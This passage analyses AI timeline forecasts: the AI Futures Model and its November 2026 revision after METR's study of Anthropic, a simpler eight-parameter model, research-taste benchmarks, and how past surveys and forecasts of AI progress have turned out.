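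Lifland and colleagues accept that the staff probably exaggerate, but argue that this doesn't affect the growth rate unless the exaggeration has been getting worse. That is correct if the staff overstate the gain by a constant factor, but if they overstate their total speed by a constant factor, the true gain grows faster than the reported one. With a 15% overstatement of speed, the real uplift would have risen from 1.09x to 3.48x, so the gain would have doubled almost five times rather than the reported three and a half. With the 1.5-fold overstatement that METR found in its first trial, AI would still have been slowing the staff down at the time of the earlier survey, so the gain would have no doubling time.

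### Inside the AI Futures Model

The full AI Futures Project model forecasts the later milestones as well, which requires it to represent how AI changes the pace of its own development. At each step, the simulation goes round a loop:

1. Training compute and software efficiency together give effective compute, which determines how capable the company's AI is.
2. More capable AI can do a larger share of coding tasks. The model adds this work to that of human programmers.
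3. Coding labour and chips determine how many experiments the company can run.
4. Research taste, human or artificial, determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
5. What it learns makes software more efficient, which raises effective compute at the next step.

Most of the feedback comes from coding until the Automated Coder arrives, and mainly from research taste afterwards, because extra programmers are of limited use when chips are scarce. Lifland assumes that a company's best researcher has 4 times the taste of its median one, and Halstead puts the ratio at 4.35. The forecasters differ more over how quickly AI's taste improves, which Lifland sets at 2.3 on the model's scale, Halstead at 2.69 and Kokotajlo at 3.

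The share of coding that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. If the curve levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always be better at some coding task, and the Automated Coder might never arrive. The developers therefore let the curve level off at 105% by default and treat coding as fully automatic once it crosses 100%. With everything else the same, a ceiling of 101% would put the crossing point about one and a half times as far beyond the middle of the curve.

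In August the developers also began to simulate the leading company's training runs. Retraining takes time, which makes the fastest transitions to superintelligence less likely.

### Three ways to place the Automated Coder

The loop does not determine how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, so the first version of the model estimated this using METR's time horizon. A forecaster chose a time horizon that seemed long enough, and the model calculated the effective compute needed to reach it. Forecasters' choices have varied widely. Kokotajlo cut his required time horizon from three years to one in early 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

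Since August the developers have preferred coding uplift. They specify today's uplift and the current doubling time of the gain. These two inputs fix the shape of the automation curve, and the model calculates where full automation lies on it. An Automated Coder's uplift is easier to estimate than its time horizon, but the result still depends on knowing today's uplift.

The third method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the model extends this relationship to the revenue a company might have when it first builds an Automated Coder. Reaching 100 times today's revenue, for example, would take another 30 ECI points, or two years at the model's August rate of 15 points a year. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company reserves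 for customers. Lifland and colleagues allow for this by assuming that revenue now grows 5x to 7x a year, although Anthropic's had grown 10x a year for several years.

For each method, the model simulates many histories, drawing the inputs for each one at random from ranges that a forecaster has given. The dates at which these histories reach a milestone form the forecast distribution. Each forecaster then decides how much weight to give the three methods.

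Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for the Automated Coder, and he became slightly more confident. But this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three separate groups would be, because the methods share their assumptions about chips, staff and the effect of research on software, and each extends a trend from the same few years of models. One person also guessed all the settings. Lifland and colleagues tried not to look at the results while choosing settings, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views.

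### Adjustments by hand

None of the forecasters simply adopts the model's output. In August, Kokotajlo moved his date one month earlier because events seemed to be unfolding at about 75% of the pace in *AI 2027*. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) had first estimated this figure at 65% in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*.

An earlier model gave December 2028 for the superhuman coder, a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder, but Lifland chose 2030. With the newer model, he again set his date for the Automated Coder later than the model's, mainly to allow for mistakes or a shortage of data. He also shortened the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy.

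Halstead thought the model was too confident. It gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, which he lowered to 60% and 80%. He also capped the time between the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) at ten, five or two years in three quarters of the simulated histories. In a quarter of them, he set a minimum of six months to allow for obstacles that might be missing from the model.

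These adjustments are sensible, but they make it hard to say how much of the final forecast comes from the model. A reader who agrees with every equation could still reach a date years away from Lifland's by making a different allowance for mistakes.

### A model with eight parameters

Thomas Kwa of METR counted 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model and wanted to know whether a much simpler one would give a similar result. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes his version, which has eight. It consists of two equations:

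growth rate of S = [L / (1 − f)]^α · C^ζ · S^(−β)

f = 1 / (1 + (E / (C·S))^v)

S is software efficiency, C is compute, L is human labour and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and compute, and β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v sets how quickly automation rises after that.

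In the first equation, people work only on the tasks AI cannot do, so the labour uplift follows Amdahl's law and equals 1 / (1 − f), where f is the share of tasks AI can do. In the second equation, f never reaches 100%, so people always have some work left. Kwa chose this to keep the model conservative, and he left out research taste and faster-than-exponential growth in capability for the same reason.

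Suppose AI could do 40% of the tasks at the start of 2026 and v is one third. Reaching 99% then requires about 3 million times as much effective compute. Kwa assumes that software was improving 5x a year and compute was growing 2.6x a year, so effective compute was growing 13x a year. At that constant rate, AI would reach 99% in just under six years, in late 2031. In the full simulation, the growth rate changes as automation speeds up research and the supply of chips grows more slowly. The simulation's median date for 99% automation is in 2032.

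The predicted date is most sensitive to β and v. Kwa guessed both values with little data and did not think very hard about the exact numbers. He still believes any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people deliberately slow it. He could not test the model on earlier years because AI had automated very little research before 2025.

METR's later study of Anthropic is hard to reconcile with Kwa's settings. If AI speeds up overall progress by 1.7x, software has to improve about twice as fast. Kwa gives labour so little weight that, even at the top of his range for α, doubling the pace of software progress would require a sevenfold labour uplift. An uplift that large would mean AI could already do 86% of research tasks, whereas Kwa put the share at 25% to 50% in January 2026. Either automation rose extremely quickly during the year, labour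 matters more than he assumed, or METR's estimate of AI's contribution is too high.

### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project's forecasters converted METR's figures for Anthropic into a speed-up due to AI alone:

1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72, or about 1.7x

The result is only as reliable as its two inputs, the 1.9x total speed-up and AI's 80% share of the acceleration. If the total speed-up was instead 1.3x or 3x, which METR also thought possible, AI's contribution would be 1.2x or 2.6x at the same 80% share.

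The forecasters had not expected a figure as high as 1.7x so soon. Their August model gave it less than a 4% chance by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the three. In his simple extrapolation, coding uplift is 2x in August and the gain doubles every five months, so uplift reaches only 2.5x by November. That would normally be too low for a 1.7x speed-up in overall progress, which on Redwood Research's weights requires a labour uplift of 3.7x across all research work, with coding uplift usually higher still.

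If coding uplift was 3.7x in November and the other two inputs stay the same, the Automated Coder arrives in about January 2028, four months earlier than before. A higher starting point alone does not bring the milestones into 2027. To get a much earlier date, a forecaster also has to believe that uplift is growing faster than Kokotajlo assumed.

Lifland and colleagues got their earliest date by keeping the model's existing settings and discarding every simulated history in which AI's contribution to progress did not match METR's estimate. If the model ran 10,000 histories with Kokotajlo's settings, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7x by November 2026, and only histories like these would count towards the new forecast. In the remaining histories, the median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) was February 2027.

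Filtering is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise if the model is broadly right. If the model is wrong in a way that made 1.7x look unlikely, the remaining histories will be those whose settings happened to compensate for the error, and their later course may be a poor guide to the future. The dates also depend on which conditions the histories must meet. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates became later, because most histories that matched the November figure alone were rising even more steeply than from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months.

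They also tried five simpler methods.

| Method | What it relies on | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste in a straight line | The recent pace of AI progress | July or September 2027 |
| Exponential growth in labour uplift | Staff estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Share of research at each level of automation | Anthropic's chart of its own work | Late 2027 |
| Extra uplift for each ECI point | Staff estimates | December 2027 |
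| The same, with no meaningful automation a year earlier | An assumed starting point | July 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | An assumption that software alone can sustain an acceleration | Some time in 2027 |
| AI Futures Model, filtered | METR's estimate of AI's contribution | February 2027 |

The first three methods leave out any further acceleration from automation, which would make their dates too late. But staff estimates are probably too high, which would make the dates based on them too early.

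Lifland and colleagues concluded that SAR would probably arrive during 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster. They wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain modelling errors, but thought these were very unlikely to overturn the main conclusions.

Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. The group adopted this kind of condition in August, after realising that some of its forecasters had allowed for government action and others had not. Someone who expects a slowdown should therefore give a later date, even if they agree with every number in the model.

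Cotra reached a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. If faster progress keeps producing better AI researchers, she wrote, the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One version starts from METR's finding that Anthropic made about two years' worth of progress in the past twelve months. If the pace now doubles after every two years' worth, the next two take six months, the following two take three, and all later steps combined keep the total within a year. The argument depends on the pace doubling each time. If it stayed at twice the old rate, the next two years' worth would take another twelve months.

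### How the forecast dates moved

The same forecasters have changed their minds in both directions since *AI 2027* appeared.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, median somewhat later | Superhuman coder, 2030 |
| Early 2026 | AC, late 2029 | AC, early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC, mid-2028 | AC, mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC, November 2027 | AC, January 2030 |
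| November 2026 | SAR likely in 2027 | SAR likely in 2027 |

The dates forecast in early 2026 were later mainly because the new December 2025 model assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated. That model put full coding automation three to five years later than the earlier model had. Within a year, METR's findings contradicted the assumption of a smaller speedup.

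The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains most of the change in April. METR had revised its time-horizon measurements, and new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5. The growing usefulness and revenue of coding agents also influenced them.

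In November, Lifland predicted that a milestone more advanced than the Automated Coder would arrive about two years earlier than the date he had given for the Automated Coder itself in August. METR's report was the largest reason for the change. His forecast could move back just as quickly if later measurements don't support the report's findings.

### Evidence on research taste

The step from an Automated Coder to SAR depends on research taste, which forecasters had very little data on until recently. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same separate coding agent wrote and ran the code for every model, so the test separates taste from programming skill.

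Sherburn measured taste by how much experimental compute a model needed to match the best human attempt on each problem. A model that needs half as much compute as that attempt scores 2x. Twenty-four experts made the human attempts, with at least two experts on each problem. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3x (95% confidence interval 1.15x to 4.37x), and each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as the average human attempt.

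Since December 2025, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. If the recent rate continued for another year, the best model would need about 1/37 of the experts' compute. A laboratory with such a model could learn far more from the same chips, which would weaken the argument that a compute shortage will hold back automated research.

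The acceleration disappears when the same models are ranked by their final results, which have doubled every 14.6 months with no break in the trend. Diminishing returns could explain the difference. Suppose an expert scores 80 after 10 hours of computing and 82 after 40. A model that scores 80 after 10 hours is as efficient as the expert, but one that scores 82 in the same time is four times as efficient, even though its score is only two points higher. A small improvement in score can therefore look like a large jump in taste. Both measures are useful, because efficiency matters to a laboratory short of chips, while the final result matters more to one looking for a breakthrough.

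TasteVal also gives the model its research problem, so it doesn't test the part of taste that involves choosing problems. Models seem to be much weaker at this. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers and 50% for guessing. However, the test has only 92 pairs, and it counts a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the researchers, even if they missed something the model noticed.

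In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. Across more than 90,000 proposals, the models anticipated broad directions about as well as human researchers did, but were far worse at anticipating specific methods. The test rewards resemblance to human work, so a brilliant idea that nobody else had would score badly.

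Extrapolating TasteVal alone would probably give too early a date for SAR, because SAR has to choose problems as well as experiments. This bias matters less if an AI company's research consists mostly of well-defined problems, and if a few people can choose the directions for many AI researchers.

### Sensitivity to faster-than-exponential growth

In 2025, the pseudonymous blogger titotal criticised the timelines model behind *AI 2027* for assuming that time horizons grow faster than exponentially. In that kind of growth, each doubling takes less time than the last and the time horizon becomes infinite at a finite date, so the assumption can affect the forecast more than the data does.

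The following table uses the example of an AI whose time horizon starts at five working hours and takes four months to double the first time. It compares steady doubling with a version in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

| Time horizon required for an AC | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| One working year | 35 months | 24 months |
| 100 working years | 61 months | 32 months |

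A requirement that is a hundred times longer adds more than two years if doubling is steady, but only eight months if doubling accelerates. With accelerating doubling, any requirement would be met within 40 months, so an analyst who assumes this pattern rules out a late date before looking at any measurements.

The AI Futures Model had a similar setting, and according to Kwa, changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Its developers agreed that this was a serious weakness, which was one reason they added the uplift and revenue methods. Under the uplift method, the gain from AI still grows somewhat faster than exponentially as full automation approaches, but this affects the forecast date much less.

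There is a reasonable case for some acceleration. A person who can manage a year-long project can usually manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. Automation should also speed up progress. But the strength of these effects is hard to estimate from a few years of data, and modest differences in it change the forecast date by decades.

The model is also sensitive to short bursts of progress. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, set the doubling time to one month, left the other settings at their defaults, and got a date of January 2027 for SAR. Two months of fast progress could be the start of a new trend or the result of a single good AI model, and the timeline model cannot distinguish between them.

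### Dependence on one company

Most of the new evidence in November came from Anthropic. METR's estimate used Anthropic's internal index, the uplift figures came from Anthropic's staff, and the automation levels came from its chart. Methods that appear independent could therefore all be wrong for the same reason. For example, if Anthropic's progress was partly a late recovery after adopting large-scale reinforcement learning, the estimates of pace and of AI's contribution would both be too high.

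Anthropic's redactions also prevent outsiders from checking how much of the acceleration came from AI. If AI's contribution was nearer 1.2x, it would match the 1.7x labour uplift that Greenblatt had estimated privately, which was one of the figures Kokotajlo used for his August settings. The filtered model would then have given much less reason to change the August dates.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to SAR by the end of 2028. He also thinks people should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace all along. If he is right, METR's report confirmed a trend that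 was already visible in other evidence, and the forecasts depend on the report less than they seem to.

### Benchmarks and everyday work

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have put too much trust in benchmarks. He compared time horizons estimated from ECI scores with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the estimates for the same models were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data indicated and 41 times longer than Google's. These ratios imply 80% time horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. For the best models of September 2026, the benchmark trend gives an 80% time horizon of nearly 27 hours.

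Naam also found that the gap was growing, since OpenAI's internal time horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October. This growth is a more serious problem for the forecasts than the gap itself. If real work were always 33 times harder than benchmarks, a forecaster could correct for it by raising the requirement for an Automated Coder, but a growing gap means the benchmark trend is the wrong one to extend.

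However, very short 80% horizons can be misleading. Some requests fail because the instructions are unclear or the idea can't work, however long the task is. If 15% of requests fail for these reasons, an agent has to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and it may manage that only on very short tasks. The same agent can still be useful on long tasks, as OpenAI's agents were when they completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks that researchers gave them.

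Anthropic's models may also be further ahead than OpenAI's or Google's, and Naam acknowledges that he used little or no Anthropic data because the company has published less detail. He calls on Anthropic to release comparable figures, which would show whether the faster progress METR measured on well-specified tasks also appears in ordinary research.

### Forecasters with longer timelines

Several well-known arguments for later dates are from 2025. In April, Ege Erdil, a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, argued that AI was still decades from automating most work, partly because research depends on more than researchers' labour. The forecasting company FutureSearch contributed a later estimate to the research behind *AI 2027*, putting the superhuman coder in the early 2030s. In October, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy said that agents able to work like employees were about a decade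 away, partly because current agents could not keep learning from experience.

These forecasts came before the coding agents of 2026 and METR's study of Anthropic, but their arguments still apply where the new evidence is thin. Faster progress on benchmarks does not show that AI can learn on the job, and a doubling of research speed at one company does not show that the rest of the economy will change quickly. Some people who expected slower progress have since changed their minds. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed both Erdil and Karpathy in 2025, now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

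## How earlier forecasts have turned out

Nobody can yet score a forecast that puts superhuman AI in 2027 or 2047. But the same survey respondents and forecasters also predicted nearer or narrower events, and enough of those predictions have now resolved to show where they went wrong.

### Milestones from the AI Impacts survey

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would be able to do each of 39 narrow tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, even if it chose not to. Grace and colleagues give the full wording of every task, and whether AI has achieved a task often depends on the details of that wording.

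| Task | 50% chance by | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune an open language model after a one-sentence request | 2028 | Probably met by the end of 2025 |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Apparently not met |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write it up to conference standard | 2042 | Unclear |
| Routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, including choosing the theorems | 2045 | Partly met at most |
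| Solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics | 2050 | Met in September 2026 |

The evidence for the first row comes from RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as fine-tuning GPT-2. According to Epoch AI, the best AI score at the end of 2025 was above the human experts' baseline, though it covered only five of the seven problems. The research tasks are harder to judge. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that OpenAI released 706 significant mathematical results at once in October 2026, but proofs are not evidence that AI chose what to prove, and whether an AI's paper is good enough for a leading conference depends on the reviewers.

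The forecast for solving an open mathematics problem is the clearest miss, but the most famous proof of 2026 does not meet the survey's criteria. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs. But the survey requires an AI to solve a problem from a given list "without more input from humans", and this proof was a collaboration. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

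An earlier proof fits the survey's wording much better, because an AI system solved one problem from a list, almost exactly as the survey describes. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, gives a proof by an internal AI system that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. The problem was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI set the system on all six that were still open, and that as many as 10,000 agents worked for about 88 hours.

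The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes how independent the work was. He and Alpöge had spent nearly a year on closely related problems, partly using OpenAI's tools. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from their sessions helped to improve its models. The dispute matters more for who deserves credit than for the survey, which excludes human help after the AI receives the task but places no limit on what the AI learned in training.

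On that reading, AI met the milestone three years after the survey, whereas the respondents' median combined forecast was 27 years. The wait was arguably only two years, because under the survey's definition a task becomes feasible up to a year before a laboratory completes it.

Other forecasters did little better. In 2025, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2040, equivalent to a constant chance of about 6% a year. Even after the Navier–Stokes proof, the panel's superforecasters gave only a 10% chance that another of the problems would fall before the end of 2026, according to Williams. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. OpenAI's own researchers were also surprised, and one of them, Noam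 Brown, said, "We didn't expect it to solve any."

A question's wording can also keep it open after the event most people had in mind has happened. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) had a median of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, but it requires an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof was not the independent work of an AI, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the Navier–Stokes proof yet.

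Forecasters may also have misjudged how close the problems themselves were to being solved. Alessandro Maria Masullo had been circulating a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI, for months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking it. If it is correct, the problem was closer to a solution than most people thought, even without AI.

### Tournaments and contests

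Questions with a fixed closing date give a cleaner test. The 169 superforecasters and specialists in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament were about equally accurate overall, but both groups underestimated AI progress. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored significantly higher than participants expected on three benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and that superforecasters underestimated progress the most, despite their general forecasting skill.

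One well-known individual forecast erred in the same direction. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a forecaster gave AI about an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 and a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem. In July 2025, experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems. That was just enough for gold, so a slightly harder exam could have made the 8% forecast look well judged. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals revealed little new ability, because the five problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve.

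AI appears to have learned to forecast sooner than some people expected. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* contrasts the statistician Nate Silver's guess that AI would match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years with the economist Tyler Cowen's guess of one to two years. De Neufville writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the best models still could not compete with people in mid-2025. In July 2026, the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its benchmark.

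Cowen was much closer, though parity here means that the benchmark found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a similar near-tie in a separate contest. Ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The new gap is far too small to rule out chance, but four of the professionals still finished above every individual AI.

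The institute's current panel may again be underestimating AI progress. It expected AI's 80% time horizon on software tasks to reach three to four hours by the end of 2026. The benchmark trend that Naam used already gave nearly 27 hours in September, and even if that extrapolation is four times too long, the panel's forecast was too low.

### A survey about 2025

The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people around the start of 2025 to predict the state of AI at the end of that year. It recruited 421 participants, mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so the group expected much faster AI progress than the researchers in the AI Impacts survey.

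Epoch AI reviewed the results. The starting scores below include those of OpenAI's o3 model, whose results came out after the survey opened, so some participants based their forecasts on lower scores.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
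| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |

Two forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. On SWE-bench Verified, participants expected a gain of 16 points over o3's score, nearly twice the actual gain of 9. On Cybench, they expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. Some participants thought companies would avoid publishing high scores in computer security because these would attract scrutiny. Forecasts of published scores therefore depend partly on what forecasters expect companies to publish.

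The participants did worse at forecasting AI's effects outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion, but this explains only part of the error. Many predicted that revenue would double or triple in a year, which would have produced at most about $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew almost fivefold. The participants also overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, predicting 2% when the result was only about 0.6%.

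Participants also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings for its models, giving 60% for computer security, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Their score on these three questions was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge anyone's skill, but these forecasts did not show the accuracy that the same people showed on benchmarks.

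Participants who expected HLMI by 2030 predicted faster progress on benchmarks than those who expected it later. The later group's forecasts were slightly more accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant. Accurate benchmark forecasts for one year therefore don't show that short timelines are right. Because nine in ten participants expected HLMI by 2040, the comparison also provides almost no evidence for or against very long timelines, such as HLMI in 2070.

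### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the numerical predictions they had made in *AI 2027* by calculating a pace multiplier for each one. A multiplier of 1 means that events are keeping up with the scenario, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario appeared in April 2025, and *AI 2027* predicted that companies would reach $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value by October, so the rise took about six months instead of about two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

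Overall, they put progress at about 65% of the scenario's speed. The largest misses included:

- Coding benchmark scores. The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%.
- Company valuations, as in the OpenAI example.
- The help that AI gives to AI research, which the authors judged to be well behind schedule.

OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. In July the authors raised their overall figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data, and in August Lifland and colleagues gave a range of 70% to 90%.

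The authors assessed their own forecast, and several of their choices affected the result. The 65% figure summarises results by category. Averaging the individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The authors chose the lowest figure because they consider the other two less informative. The original graph of time horizons contained an error. Progress was 0.66x as fast as the published curve but 1.04x as fast as a central run of the model that the authors had meant to show, so the forecast looks too fast or nearly right depending on which curve is used.

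The descriptive predictions leave even more room for judgement. In the scenario, coding agents took instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. Lifland and Kokotajlo did not think people used agents this way very much, but they gave the prediction credit because agents had become more autonomous. They also marked down the prediction about AI's contribution to research, mainly because they had lowered their own estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025, so they were comparing one of their guesses with another.

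The AI Futures Project published its predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, so outsiders can grade the predictions differently. The AI Digest survey is only a partial check on those grades, because the project collaborated on Epoch AI's review of the survey. Still, both the project's grading and Epoch AI's review found, using public numbers, that progress on SWE-bench Verified was slower than predicted and revenue growth was at least as fast.

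The multiplier of 0.65 is weak evidence about the scenario's later stages, because it comes from the slow opening year and the scenario speeds up sharply once AI takes over research. The scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence runs through 2027, about 21 to 33 months after publication. If events stayed at 65% of the scenario's speed, dividing those figures by 0.65 would move the transition to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

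### Forecasts of acceleration

By November, the item that had looked furthest behind the scenario was ahead of it. Lifland and colleagues derived a 1.7x speed-up from METR's study of Anthropic, a level the scenario doesn't reach until five months later. Even in Kokotajlo's August distribution, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was less than 4%.

A 4% event should happen about once in every 25 such forecasts, so one case cannot prove that the model was wrong. It would, however, raise the odds of a model that had given the event a 20% chance fivefold relative to Kokotajlo's distribution. The group treats its model as having been wrong and has explored several explanations, but could not reach a strong conclusion about which part failed.

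Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x, was also well below METR's central figures. If he meant the speed-up due to AI, it should be compared with METR's estimate of 1.7x for AI's contribution, not its total of about 2x. That is still a 70% gain, more than twice the 30% at the top of his range. But at the low end of what METR thought possible, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2x, which is within his range, so his forecast has failed only if METR's central estimate is roughly right.

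Mowshowitz thinks forecasters should have believed the companies' own accounts sooner, but they had reasons to be skeptical. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the unsigned website AI Forecast Ledger, had resolved five prominent public predictions by September and marked four as misses, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest predictions, so its 20% success rate doesn't fairly estimate how often company leaders are right, but the misses show that believing those leaders has also led to large errors.

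### Whether the errors lean one way

Most of the errors on technical ability came from forecasters expecting AI to improve more slowly than it did. A simple count of errors exaggerates this pattern because some of the forecast dates are still in the future. If the median date for a survey task was 2035, the task can only have resolved by now if it arrived early, so every such task that has resolved makes the respondents look too cautious.

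A fair test would add up the chances that respondents gave to all 39 tasks by the end of 2026 and compare the total with the number that AI had achieved by then. If 20 of the tasks each had a 10% chance, about two should be achieved by that date, years before their medians, even if the forecasts were well calibrated. Eight would be evidence that the forecasts were biased toward later dates.

The tournament and the AI Digest survey avoid this problem because their questions closed on fixed dates whatever happened. Tournament forecasters still clearly underestimated progress, while respondents to the AI Digest survey underestimated it by a smaller margin and less consistently. However, the questions are not independent. One unexpected advance, such as reasoning models, can raise scores in mathematics, coding and security together, so a dozen misses may reflect a single mistake about how fast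 language models would improve.

The direction of the error also depends on who was forecasting and what they were asked. Superforecasters with no special interest in AI underestimated progress on benchmarks. *AI 2027* was too fast on most of its numerical forecasts for 2025, and so were company leaders who predicted rapid changes at work. Revenue is an exception, because even a group that expected HLMI within a few years predicted only about half the actual revenue. Moving every forecast earlier to correct for past caution would have made the SWE-bench and public-opinion forecasts worse.

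### From benchmarks to HLMI

AI solved a famous open mathematics problem 24 years before the survey's median date. The respondents had expected this to happen three years after HLMI and ten years after AI could wire a house, so they were wrong about the order of events as well as the speed. If hard mathematics was never one of the last obstacles to HLMI, solving it early is much weaker evidence that AI will overcome the others early and reach HLMI similarly far ahead of the survey's 2047 date.

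Mathematics suits current AI unusually well, because computers can check proofs and thousands of agents can attempt a problem and discard their failures. Williams raises the possibility that AI will solve the hardest mathematics problems while struggling to plan a wedding. Similarly, a model can beat experts on benchmarks of AI research without being able to do their jobs. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks give quick, clear feedback and rarely require several things to happen in parallel, unlike research in a codebase of millions of lines.

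This is also why people with very different timelines can make equally good benchmark forecasts. Lifland and the more sceptical Ege Erdil could agree on next year's scores and still disagree about how much those scores matter. Results they both expected cannot settle that dispute. Outcomes on which they differ would be better tests, such as how many jobs AI can do from start to finish or how quickly it spreads through ordinary businesses.

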